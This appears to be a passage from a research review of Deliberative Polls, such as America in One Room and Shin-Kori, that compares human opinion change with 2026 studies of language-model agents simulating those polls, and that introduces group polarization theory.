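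The difference is clearer in the variance, which measures how spread out the ratings are. In the 2022 control group, the variance fell on all but two of the 71 questions. Among the deliberators, it rose on 28 and fell on 43. In the 2023 poll, it rose on only 4 of 44 questions. Deliberation can evidently leave people further apart on some questions and closer together on others. However, these figures cover all participants, so they do not show whether opinions polarized or converged within the small groups.

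Goyal and colleagues also found that people with extreme opinions moved towards the average, but the controls did so almost as strongly. In 2022, the correlation that measures this was 0.591 for deliberators and 0.582 for controls. In America in One Room, participants who started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 polarized proposals. Some of this movement would be expected without deliberation, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down. But Fishkin and colleagues found that these participants moved significantly more than similar people in the control group on all 26 proposals, which is evidence that deliberation contributed.

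### Is it the briefing or the discussion?

Few Deliberative Polls include a group that reads the briefing but never meets, which is the human equivalent of a sealed monologue. The control groups in America in One Room and both Meta polls received no briefing, so those polls can only show the combined effect of reading the briefing and meeting.

Fishkin and colleagues cite two experiments that tested information separately from discussion, by Farrar and colleagues (2010) and Sandefur and colleagues (2020). They summarize the results as showing little or no opinion change among people who only received information. If this held in general, it would be strong evidence that discussion changes opinions, but it rests on only two experiments.

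A disputed local poll in South Korea suggests that opinions can change more in the early stages than in the final one. In 2020, residents near the Wolseong nuclear plant considered whether to expand its storage for spent fuel. The Asia Business Daily, in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*, reports that support for the expansion rose from 58.6 percent at the orientation to 80 percent in the second survey, and was 81.4 percent at the end.

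*Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* statistically compares the parts of the Shin-Kori process. Participants who got more out of the process were more likely to change their choice, and small-group discussion was particularly strongly linked to changing. Televised debates were linked to support for abandoning the reactors, and expert debates to support for finishing them. However, people may rate a discussion as useful because they changed their minds in it, so these results do not show which came first.

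Westwood studied who spoke to whom in the 2004 poll, in which 264 participants in 15 groups held five one-hour discussions by voice chat. Coders identified every statement addressed to a particular person and rated how well the speaker justified it. On four issues, each justified statement from a more liberal participant was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative participants had smaller effects, and only on three of the issues. Learning more facts did not predict opinion change.

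These results fit persuasion, but regression to the mean could also explain them. A very conservative participant hears mostly from people who are more liberal. But that participant is also likely to give a less conservative answer the second time even without being persuaded, because extreme answers tend to be followed by milder ones. Westwood's model does not remove this problem, because it includes how far each person was from the group's median opinion but not on which side.

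Goyal and colleagues provide stronger evidence from another online event, in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. They had GPT-4o rate each statement as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). Groups whose statements were one point more supportive on average moved about 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the 0 to 10 scale, after adjusting for their starting opinion. Among people who said nothing about that proposal, this difference was still 1.19 points.

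The silent participants matter because their own change of mind cannot have produced the supportive statements. The organizers also assigned people to groups at random and gave them all the same kind of briefing, so the briefing alone does not easily explain why groups moved differently. Goyal and colleagues still warn against interpreting this as causal, since groups can differ in ways the model does not measure.

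They also found that supportive statements were more strongly linked to opinion change when speakers gave more examples and anecdotes, but not when their points were more novel. Storytelling was one of the weakest skills of the GPT-4o agents that Karanam and colleagues tested. If examples are a large part of what persuades people, agents may lack some of what makes human discussion effective.

Together, the studies make it likely that people influence one another in Deliberative Polls. They don't establish what share of the change in opinions comes from discussion, and that share probably differs between topics.

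### How long the changes last

The final survey of a Deliberative Poll usually takes place on the last day, when the arguments are still fresh. Kim and Yim argue that at Shin-Kori even the last presentation affected the answers. Participants could write down what the government should do after the decision, and they mentioned the needs of local residents and businesses 189 times, although the materials and debates had hardly covered relocation or compensation. Just before the survey, the final presentation against the reactors had described residents asking to be moved. This suggests that the presentation affected the written comments, but it may not have affected the vote, which the side that gave it lost.

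Fishkin and colleagues answer "both no and yes" to whether the effects of America in One Room last. Some changes faded in later surveys, but others did not. More than a year later, participants still differed strongly from the control group in how they intended to vote. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the event, likewise describes more moderate attitudes in the short run and more civic engagement in the long run. It includes a discussion question about why people "ultimately went back to their old views".

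A simulation should therefore be compared with the survey taken at the end of the event, not with participants' opinions a year later. Finding out what people would still value after reflection is harder, because the evidence from human participants doesn't clearly show which changes last.

### Who takes part, who writes the briefing, and which way opinion moves

People who give up a weekend to discuss politics probably differ from people who decline. Organizers survey people before inviting them so they can compare those who come with those who stay away. They also pay participants, 850,000 won each at Shin-Kori. In America in One Room, deliberators and controls started with similar feelings about the opposing party. Democrats' ratings of Republicans were 19.5 among deliberators and 21.8 among controls, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats were 20.2 and 19.5. Even with similar starting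 attitudes, willing participants could be more open to changing their minds.

This problem is serious for anyone inferring what the whole public would conclude. It is less serious when testing a simulation, as long as each agent stands for someone who took part. If researchers instead build their agents from a sample of the general public, the simulated results could differ from the human ones even with a perfect model.

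Bias from the choice of briefing materials is harder to rule out. America in One Room had opposing experts and a nonpartisan committee check its materials. At Shin-Kori, each side wrote its own chapter and could add footnotes disputing the other's claims. Even so, the Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which favored finishing the reactors, complained that its opponents had accepted only 2 of its side's 19 objections and put 5 more in footnotes. The society was not neutral, and its side won anyway. But the dispute shows that the two sides have to negotiate what counts as balanced, and a different compromise could have produced a different vote.

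Outside events can also influence participants. Kim, Lee and Lim note that people at Shin-Kori could follow press reports and social media reactions during the session. In *Why deliberative polling?*, Fishkin had recommended interviewing a control group from the original 20,000 at the time of the final weekend. Without a control group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the event from the effect of the national debate around it.

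No general rule predicts which way opinion will move. In America in One Room, Republicans became more favorable to immigration, while Democrats became less favorable to several expensive programs. Opposing camps tend to move closer together, but not always. Fishkin and colleagues expect convergence mainly where the parties start far apart, and it was significant on only five of the 21 less polarized proposals. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) reports that learning during the Shin-Kori deliberation deepened political divides.

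Opinions in Deliberative Polls move in different directions on different questions. This makes the polls harder to generalize from but more useful for testing simulations, because a model that always moves agents to the left, or always towards the middle, will be wrong on some of the questions.

### Which findings can serve as a test

Large changes that exceed those in a control group are the most reliable results to test a simulation against. A simulation of America in One Room should show large drops in Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave first and in Democratic support for the newborn bond. The direction of change among Republicans on the wealth tax should not count for or against the simulation, because their average rose by a negligible 0.08 points. Finding some significant changes is too easy a test, because with 47 questions and the usual 5 percent threshold,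 two or three would be significant by chance.

There is also fairly firm evidence that fewer people are undecided after deliberating. The number of undecided participants fell from about 130 to 13 at Shin-Kori. In the 2022 Meta poll, "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among deliberators and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent among controls. A simulation cannot reproduce this fall if its survey forces every agent to pick a side.

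Opinion mixing and the uneven changes in spread are good tests of whether agents move as individuals. A simulation fails if all its agents move in parallel or if their opinions converge on every question. I would treat the exact values of τ as provisional because both polls were online and about technology.

The remaining findings are too uncertain to count for or against a simulation: that deliberation generally brings opposing camps together, that its effects last, and that discussion accounts for a particular share of the change. A simulation of Shin-Kori could match the final percentage even if its agents never changed their opinions, so a better test is whether undecided agents form opinions and split about six to four.

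## Simulated Deliberative Polls compared with real ones

Two studies from 2026 ran language model agents through part of a real Deliberative Poll and compared the agents' opinion changes with the participants'. Wali and Tayyab simulated America in One Room, and Jang and colleagues simulated the Shin-Kori reactor poll. None of the eleven models tested reproduced the human results, but some of the reported failures are better supported than others.

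### America in One Room, with a briefing but no discussion

Wali and Tayyab wrote a persona for each of the 526 participants. They kept 72 of the survey's 107 questions: 47 on policy, nine on facts, seven on values, four on whether people feel able to influence politics, and five on what participants thought of "those people". The models answered each question twice per persona, in separate prompts, and the second prompt began with the balanced briefing that the participants had received. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions for every persona, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 for every persona, and three other models answered 20 for a sample of 100 personas.

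The main result comes from the five questions about "those people", which Wali and Tayyab treat as a measure of hostility to the opposing party. Respondents rated statements such as "They just don't know enough" from 0 (disagree) to 10 (agree).

| | Average change on the five statements | Category |
|---|---|---|
| People | -0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | -1.36 | Overshoot |
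| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

No model matched people in both direction and size, so an organizer's conclusions would depend on which model they used. An organizer using GPT-5.1 would conclude that balanced information makes people more hostile, one using Gemini that it has a large positive effect, and one using DeepSeek that it has no effect.

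GPT-5.1's reversal appeared in all three political groups. Its simulated Democrats moved by +0.37, its Republicans by +0.41 and its independents by +0.69, while the human participants in each group moved slightly down.

### What the hostility score measures

One of the five statements, that "those people" have good reasons but there are better ones on the other side, is favorable. Participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, a sign of less hostility, but this rise is counted as more hostility in the average. With the sign of that statement reversed, the change is about -0.62 for people, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and -1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1's change is still in the wrong direction, but Gemini's is about twice the human change, rather than the six and a half times that Wali and Tayyab report. The overshoots of Claude and Llama are probably also smaller than the reported factors of five and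 seven, because the corrected human change is three times as large as the reported one.

The individual statements show another complication:

| "Those people" ... | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| just don't know enough | 5.97 → 5.96 | 4.75 → 6.03 | 6.22 → 5.03 |
| believe some untrue things | 7.67 → 7.37 | 4.47 → 4.93 | 5.73 → 3.37 |
| are not thinking clearly | 6.03 → 4.61 | 5.54 → 5.71 | 6.87 → 3.63 |
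| look out for their own interests | 7.52 → 7.17 | 7.16 → 7.83 | 7.69 → 7.82 |
| have good reasons | 5.02 → 6.02 | 7.59 → 7.51 | 5.54 → 5.43 |

About half of GPT-5.1's rise comes from the first statement, on which people did not change. There, GPT-5.1's agents started more than a point below the people and ended within a tenth of a point of them. Wali and Tayyab argue that comparing changes cancels out any error in the starting answers, but that is true only if the error stays the same throughout. Here the error almost disappeared, and the score counts that as a reversal.

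On "not thinking clearly", human participants became much less hostile. Scores for GPT-5.1's simulated Democrats and Republicans also fell, by 0.60 and 0.20 points, but scores for its independents rose by 1.16, which made the average change positive. Independents have no opposing party, so it is hard to say what their answers measure.

The human participants may not have been thinking of a party. *How to Have a Civil Discussion About Politics Around the Holiday Table*, by an organizer of the event, says the "good reasons" statement was about people with whom participants strongly disagreed, who could include members of their own party. The agents' prompts keep the phrase "those people" without explaining it.

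Wali and Tayyab partly address this with a run that names the opposing party in the statements and leaves out independents. Gemini's change shrank from -1.36 to -0.34, which they call near-human. GPT-5.1's was +0.24, compared with about +0.39 for the same Democrats and Republicans under the vague wording. So GPT-5.1 still moved in the opposite direction from humans, though by less, while most of Gemini's overshoot seems to depend on the wording.

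### The irrelevant briefing

In Wali and Tayyab's run with irrelevant articles, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both moved by -0.75, even though an article about pasta gives no reason to think better of one's political opponents. Wali and Tayyab calculate a human change less than a third as large.

They attribute GPT-5.1's reversal to political content. The run with irrelevant articles supports this, since the prompts differed only in the articles and GPT-5.1's results differed by 1.25 points. But the irrelevant articles alone produced more than half of Gemini's -1.36. Relative to the irrelevant run, the political briefing moved Gemini by -0.61 and GPT-5.1 by +1.25, which makes Gemini look much better and GPT-5.1 much worse.

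The cause of the -0.75 is unclear. The prompt for the first survey opens with the question, but the prompt for the second opens with a long text, and any long text might weaken the influence of the persona. The model might also take "those people" to mean whoever the text was about, and an article on gardening is unlikely to be about Democrats. The human figure of -0.21 is not ideal either, because it is the participants' raw change, not adjusted for any change among people who didn't take part.

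### Does "self-sycophancy" explain the failures?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Wali and Tayyab coin the term self-sycophancy for a model that conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. In their account, GPT-5.1 acts out the stereotype that partisans dislike the other side, while Gemini acts out the stereotype that they favor their own.

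Their main evidence is the run with named parties, in which agents also rated the statements about their own party.

| | Change toward the opposing party | Change toward own party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.24 | -1.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | -0.34 | +0.42 |

Positive numbers mean more agreement with the statements, most of which are negative. GPT-5.1's agents became a little harsher on the other party and much kinder to their own, which fits the theory well. Gemini's agents became kinder to the other party and harsher on their own, which is the opposite of favoritism unless the one favorable statement drove the average. Wali and Tayyab give no human results for the statements about people's own party, so there is no basis for calling one of these changes an overshoot and the other a reversal.

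They also point out that GPT-5.1 reversed on four of the five hostility questions but only 12 of the 47 policy questions, as one would expect if stereotypes about partisans were the cause. This is weak evidence because there are only five hostility questions, and they acknowledge that the difference is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Removing the party label from Gemini's personas also left about two-thirds of its overshoot. Other details such as race and region still hint at a person's party, but the overshoot would probably have shrunk more if stereotypes about partisans were the cause.

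Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that answers alone cannot reveal the process inside the model. Self-sycophancy seems to describe GPT-5.1's behavior on these questions reasonably well, but Gemini's poorly.

### Attempted remedies

Wali and Tayyab tried several changes to the prompts. The sizes below are multiples of the uncorrected human change of -0.21.

| Change to the simulation | Model | Hostility questions with a reversal | Size of the average change |
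|---|---|---|---|
| Add other agents' opinions | GPT-5.1 | 80% → 20% | +0.50 → +0.17 |
| Add other agents' opinions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 20% | 6.5 → 18 times human |
| Ask for reasoning before the answer | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 0% | 5.7 times human |
| Put the persona before the briefing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 0% | 5.6 times human |
| Remove the party label | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 20% | 4.3 times human |

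None of the changes to the simulation corrected both the direction and the size of the opinion shifts. Adding other agents' opinions, which brings the simulation closer to the real event, helped GPT-5.1 but pushed Gemini to a shift of almost four points on a ten-point scale. The missing discussion alone therefore cannot explain the gap between Gemini and the participants.

### People who met and agents who read

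Fishkin and colleagues would not have expected a briefing alone to affect people the way a long weekend of discussion does. They warn that in a partisan setting, information alone is likely to "backfire" and entrench people's views.

Nobody surveyed a group that only read the briefing for America in One Room, so the right human benchmark for the main test is unknown. If such readers would not have changed, DeepSeek's +0.02 would be the best result in the study. If they would have become more hostile, GPT-5.1's reversal might be accurate. Increased hostility seems unlikely, because a 2019 study by Wood and Porter, which Wali and Tayyab cite, found essentially no backfire among 10,100 people across 52 issues.

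The mismatch in treatment matters most for the hostility questions. Fishkin and colleagues expect warmer feelings based on research about contact between hostile groups. Such contact works best when members meet as equals and cooperate on a common task. In Dallas, the small groups' common task was to agree on questions for the experts. A briefing on immigration and taxes involves neither contact nor cooperation. Wali and Tayyab also left out the feeling thermometers, which measure feelings about the parties directly.

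The policy questions may be a fairer test, since the briefing was about policy. GPT-5.1's average change on these questions differed from people's by only 0.04 points. But the average combines proposals that became more popular with proposals that became less popular, so large errors on individual proposals can cancel out.

The sizes of individual changes, regardless of direction, are more informative. Participants' policy ratings changed by an average of 1.98 points. The table gives the share of policy ratings that changed by less than two points:

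| People | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 92% | 86% | 94% | 84% | 85% |

About one in seven human ratings changed by five points or more, and practically none of GPT-5.1's did. Some of the human change is noise from answering the same question twice, and some may come from the discussions. Still, the study's most convincing result is probably that hardly any simulated participants changed their minds about a policy the way many real ones did. This holds for all five models and does not depend on who "those people" are.

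### Korean personas before and after discussion

Jang and colleagues first compared the starting opinions of their 640 census-based personas with the results of two national surveys, of 3,008 and 2,800 people, on eight policy questions. The personas' answers differed from the survey results by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The difference for the main model, GPT-6-sol, was 31 points.

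They then ran evenly split groups of six both as debates and as sealed monologues. This was possible on seven of the eight questions. The table gives GPT-6-sol's results on five of them:

| Option (and alternative) | People choosing it | Model without a persona | Personas | Agents choosing it after debate, of 6 | After sealed monologues, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt to climate change (shift to clean energy) | 70% | 1% | 97% | 5.95 | 6.00 |
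| Renewable technology (recycling technology) | 51% | 100% | 12% | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Easier housing loans (priority for new homes) | 53% | 49% | 98% | 5.70 | 5.55 |
| Tax benefits for families (cash support) | 56% | 0% | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Environmental penalties (voluntary efforts) | 54% | 18% | 43% | 2.50 | 1.95 |

Personas affect the answers. On climate policy, they moved GPT-6-sol from almost never choosing adaptation to almost always choosing it, but people were far more divided. Across all eight questions, the average error was 41 points without a persona and 30 with four demographic attributes. Personas with a full life story did no better, with an average error of 31 points.

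The personas were no better at representing differences between groups. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as older and younger people. GPT-6-sol's personas differed in the same direction as the real groups in 49 of them and in the opposite direction in 51. Personas who shared a sex, age group, education level and region were also much too alike. On the original questionnaire, which had longer lists of options, two such personas picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people who shared those traits.

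Using the original questionnaire instead of the two-option format did not reduce the error. On the seven questions that could be compared, the average error was 31 points with the original questionnaire and 29 with two options. The two-option format could have caused some of the error because the human respondents had ranked five to nine options on most questions. A set of American personas was off by 33 points on five questions from the Pew Research Center.

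### What moved the agents

The groups started evenly divided, and most ended with a clear majority. Letting agents read one another's messages made almost no difference to the average result in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, the first option gained somewhat more support in debates.

Random answers do not explain the majorities, because merely repeating the survey changed 16 percent of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the groups close to an even split. Drift towards the default stance, which Taubenfeld and colleagues observed in their partisan debates, does not fully explain them either. On the climate and technology questions in the table, most of GPT-6-sol's personas chose the opposite of its default stance, and the groups ended on the side of those personas. It seems that an agent writing out its own reasons arrives at the model's typical answer for people like its persona,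 even if it began as one of the few exceptions.

The average hides some influence between agents. Overall, GPT-6-sol's debates differed from its monologues by 0.32 more agents per group than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. On environmental penalties, the only question on which its personas were fairly evenly divided, that excess was 1.20. Other agents' messages may therefore matter more on questions where the model does not already favor one answer for nearly every persona. Most of the study's questions were not of this kind, so the study may understate the effect discussion can have.

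### One sentence that stops the movement

Reminding agents of their starting position had a far larger effect on whether they changed sides than letting them hear one another. Without a reminder, 40 to 49 percent of agents in the balanced groups changed sides over three rounds, depending on the model. With a one-line reminder of the side they had chosen, 0 to 15 percent did. When the researchers assigned the sides to match population statistics, the reminder again reduced changes, though 27 percent of Claude-Haiku-5.5's agents still switched.

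A further experiment with GPT-6-sol suggests why. Each agent began by arguing for an assigned side, and none had switched sides afterwards. When Jang and colleagues removed the agent's own messages from the transcript in its survey prompt, 47 percent of agents ended up on the other side. Removing another agent's messages from the same side had no effect, so an agent's answers depend heavily on what it has already written. The researchers do not know whether this is a kind of consistency, self-persuasion, or a tendency to treat a stated position as an instruction.

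Depending on which of two reasonable prompts the designer uses, half the members of a simulated group can change sides or none can. Without human data to choose between the prompts, the amount of opinion change in the simulation reflects the prompt more than the public. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to forecast a deliberation.

### The Shin-Kori panel in simulation

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from individual records in the first Shin-Kori survey. They chose the records to match the real panel's combination of initial opinion, sex and age. Each persona included the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and the party they supported. In the main run, it did not include their opinion on the reactors.

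The agents answered the survey, read a summary of about 340 Korean characters from each side, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favor of finishing the reactors among those who chose a side:

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
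| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

All six models ended with a majority for abandoning the reactors, while the real panel voted to finish them. The models diverged from the panel at different stages. Among the agents of GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek and Claude-Haiku, support for finishing the reactors changed by less than four points during the discussion, which is fairly close to the panel's lack of movement, but it was already at the wrong level when the discussion began. GPT-6-luna and Qwen were within about four points of the panel after the summaries and then lost 18 points in the discussion. They also lost 12 to 20 points in the monologues, so most of this decline did not require other agents.

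The panel's support rose by two points after weeks of study, but the summaries lowered the agents' support in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points. Jang and colleagues tested only one pair of short summaries, and different arguments or emphasis might have moved the agents differently.

Some results were better. When agents had the option of reserving judgment, the undecided share fell in every model:

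| | Undecided before information | Undecided after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 35.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6-sol | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-6-luna | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 20% | 2% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 46% | 27% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 31% | 7% |

One of the firmer findings about human deliberation is that fewer participants are undecided afterwards, and most of the models reproduced this fairly well. But the simulated split between supporters, opponents and undecided participants differed from the panel's by much more than sampling error would explain. It was about as far off after the monologues.

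The agents also reflected real divisions between groups. When two groups of respondents, divided by sex, age, region or party, differed by more than five points, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They did far better here than on the eight policy questions, perhaps because these personas included a party and nuclear power had become a partisan issue. The agents were less accurate about each group's level, with average errors of 10 to 32 points.

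In another run, the prompt included the respondent's real first answer, and the final shares rose to between 43 and 54 percent. For two models, the difference from the panel was no longer statistically significant. But the agents had mostly repeated the human answer in the prompt. Among those whose own answer after the summaries had been different, 88 to 100 percent ended on the side they were given.

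### Whose argument it is, and which reactor

Jang and colleagues also tested how much weight agents give to one another. They showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label identifying the source.

| Source of the argument | GPT-6-sol agents who switched | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last message | 93% | 81–93% |
| No source | 75% | 36–91% |
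| An expert | 34% | 15–76% |
| Another participant | 18% | 10–57% |

In every model, the same argument was less effective when it came from another participant than when it had no source. This helps explain why debates and monologues ended so similarly. There is no human version of this test, and people may also discount what a stranger says. But in the online event that Goyal and colleagues studied, even people who said nothing about a proposal tended to shift their views in the direction of the statements made in their group, so human discussion probably depends more on what others say than simulated discussion does.

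The remaining test was whether the models' memory of the real outcome affected the simulations. All the models could state the panel's real recommendation, but their agents reached the opposite one, so knowing the outcome was evidently not enough to reproduce it. When the plant was disguised, no model came more than two points closer to the panel's final result, and three moved further away: GPT-6-sol fell from 44 to 37 percent, Claude-Haiku from 37 to 20 and GPT-6-luna from 45 to 19. The real names may have made these simulations look more accurate than they were, either because the models remembered the outcome or because they associated the place with support for nuclear power.

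The personas and the human data also limit the comparison. The personas have only five attributes, which leave out most of what might decide a person's view of nuclear power, such as having experienced the nearby 2016 earthquake or having a job in the industry. The organizers never released individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only totals, and nobody knows whether the agents who changed sides resembled the people who did.

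### What the two studies establish together

Neither study found a model whose simulated public changed its opinions as the real one did, and the errors went in different directions. In America in One Room, some models produced too much change, one produced almost none and one produced change in the wrong direction. In the Shin-Kori simulation, discussion changed support by between -18 and +11 points. An organizer therefore can't apply one correction to all language models, and would have to measure the error of a particular model and prompt against a similar human event. Wali and Tayyab recommend roughly this, though an organizer who has already run such an event has less need of the simulation.

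The studies do not show that a faithful simulation is impossible. Neither gave its agents an event comparable to the human one. Both used short demographic personas, and in both the agents' starting opinions often didn't match those of the human participants. It is hard to reproduce an argument's effect on an agent that didn't hold the view the argument was supposed to change.

The results also cover a limited range of models. Wali and Tayyab ran their simulations in December 2025 and January 2026, so their five models are now at least a year old. Jang and colleagues ran theirs between August and October 2026 and included the GPT-6 generation, but several of their models are smaller, cheaper versions sold for high-volume use. Both teams switched off extended reasoning wherever a model had that setting. The only partial exception is the run in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, reasoned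 before answering. It is therefore still unknown how the strongest current models would behave with extended reasoning.

### More encouraging results from related tests

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used simulated participants to reproduce the opinion changes of a Deliberative Poll. Some related experiments have had better results.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tests the assumptions behind simulated social media debates by comparing agents with matched human participants. When the agents started with realistic opinions, their changes of opinion did not differ significantly from the human changes. They became steadily less accurate as their starting opinions became less realistic. Some models did better than others. The lack of a significant difference does not establish that the agents matched the humans,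 because even a large difference may not be significant in a small sample. But the results support the suspicion that wrong starting opinions caused some of the errors in the simulated polls.

Zhu and colleagues simulated experiments on whether groups share the biases that make individuals hawkish in foreign policy, such as taking risks to avoid a loss or rejecting a proposal because a rival made it. Their simulated groups matched the direction of the human effect in five of six comparisons. The groups had a narrow choice to make and a treatment designed to push them one way. A Deliberative Poll has balanced arguments and no intended direction, which probably makes its results harder to predict.

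*DeliberationBench* (2026) came closest to reproducing the America in One Room results, but it used real people rather than simulated ones. Participants discussed policy questions with one of six language models and rated the questions before and after. The questions came from America in One Room and from a Meta poll on generative AI. For both sets, participants' opinions tended to move more on the questions where the original deliberators' opinions had moved, and in the same direction. A control group that talked to a model about an unrelated topic showed no such relationship. This suggests that language models can present arguments that move people in roughly the way deliberation does, even though the simulated participants in the other studies did not respond to arguments as people do.

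The spread of opinion, however, changed in opposite directions. In the original polls, the standard deviation of the ratings fell by an average of 0.13 points, but after conversations with a language model it rose by 0.11 points on the American questions and 0.10 on the AI questions.

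## Group polarization among the like-minded

The small groups in a Deliberative Poll usually include people from both sides of an issue. When everyone in a group already leans the same way, discussion often makes them lean further in that direction, an effect psychologists call group polarization. It is one of the best-known findings about human groups, so a realistic simulation should reproduce it. Three teams published relevant simulations in 2026, and their results at first seem to conflict. In one, agents hardly changed their views. In another, they ended with similar views regardless of where they started, and in the third they became more extreme.

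### Measuring the shift

A group polarizes if its average opinion moves further in the direction it already leaned. On a scale whose midpoint is zero,

polarization = s × (average after − average before)

where s is +1 if the group's average was above zero before the discussion and −1 if it was below. A group with an average of exactly zero has no lean to strengthen, so it cannot polarize in this sense.

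Suppose four people rate a proposal from -3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for). They start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. Their discussion could end in any of these ways:

| Ratings after | Average | Polarization | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3 | 2.25 | +0.75 | 1.30 |
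| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | -1 | 0.50 |

A group that ends at 1, 1, 2, 2 has only moved closer together, while one that ends at 0, 3, 3, 3 has polarized even though its members disagree more than before. A simulation can therefore reproduce the spread of opinion but not the polarization, or the reverse.

Also, this group's average can rise by at most 1.5 points on the scale but can fall by 4.5, so noise in the answers tends to lower the average, which looks like moderation.

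Some researchers instead measure extremity, the average distance of members' ratings from the midpoint. If all members start and stay on the same side of the midpoint, the change in extremity equals the group's polarization. In a mixed group, the two can differ. If two members move from -2 and +2 to -3 and +3, extremity rises by one point while the group's average stays at zero.

In everyday political talk, polarization usually means a widening gap between parties. That gap grows if Democrats and Republicans meet separately and both groups polarize, but it can also grow for other reasons. In America in One Room, the gap on the Green New Deal widened even though only Republicans moved away from the middle. The participants met in mixed groups, so the party averages do not show whether any group polarized.

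In a simulation, shifts in opinion may also come from the model's default stance. If that stance is strongly in favor, agents that start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 may drift upwards whatever the other agents' views, and the numbers would look exactly like group polarization.

### Why talking to allies should push people outwards

A group does not polarize if its members all compromise equally. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, a review by Chuang and Rogers (2023), sorts mathematical models of opinion change by the kinds of influence they assume. In the classic averaging model, people move towards a weighted average of one another's opinions. If four people start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and each moves halfway to the average of the other three, they end at 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2, and the group's average stays at 1.5. The average can rise if members give extra weight to the person at 3, but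 nobody can move outside the group's starting range.

Other models assume reinforcement, in which every favorable message makes the listener more favorable, whatever the listener already thinks. Suppose four people start with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each person's rating rises by a tenth of the sum of the other three. Their ratings become 0.6, 1.5, 2.4 and 3.3, and the average rises from 1.5 to 1.95. The highest rating is now above any held at the start, though a real survey with a maximum of 3 would record it as a 3.

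Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for group polarization. One is the persuasive-arguments account, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s. It holds that members of a group that favors a proposal usually know different reasons for it. During discussion, they hear new reasons, most of them favorable, and become more convinced. This account predicts little polarization if everyone already knows the same arguments, or if someone supplies good arguments for the other side.

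According to the social-comparison account, people want others in the group to think well of them. Someone who considers herself a firm supporter may discover that others are just as firm, and then take a stronger position to stay ahead of the average. Learning the others' ratings could be enough to cause this shift, without any arguments. In *Group Polarization*, a 1986 review of the experiments, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both social comparison and persuasive arguments play a role, and that persuasive arguments generally have the larger effect.

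Neither process will necessarily work among agents. When one model writes for every agent, the agents share the same knowledge, so they may have few new arguments to offer each other. They may also offer a more balanced set of arguments than partisans would. Jang and colleagues report that most agents in their debates gave reasons for both sides, although those groups started evenly divided. Social comparison may not affect agents because they have no reputation to protect, though they may imitate people who do.

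### The human evidence

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni named the effect in *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969). They asked French students to rate statements individually, discuss them in small groups until they agreed, and then rate them individually again. On average, the students started out favorable to President de Gaulle and unfavorable to Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after the discussion. Because the ratings shifted in opposite directions, a general tendency to give higher or lower answers after discussion cannot explain the shifts.

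Psychologists have since found similar shifts in jury decisions, ethical reasoning, negotiation and risk-taking, according to a summary that Fulay and Roy (2025) quote in *The Empty Chair*.

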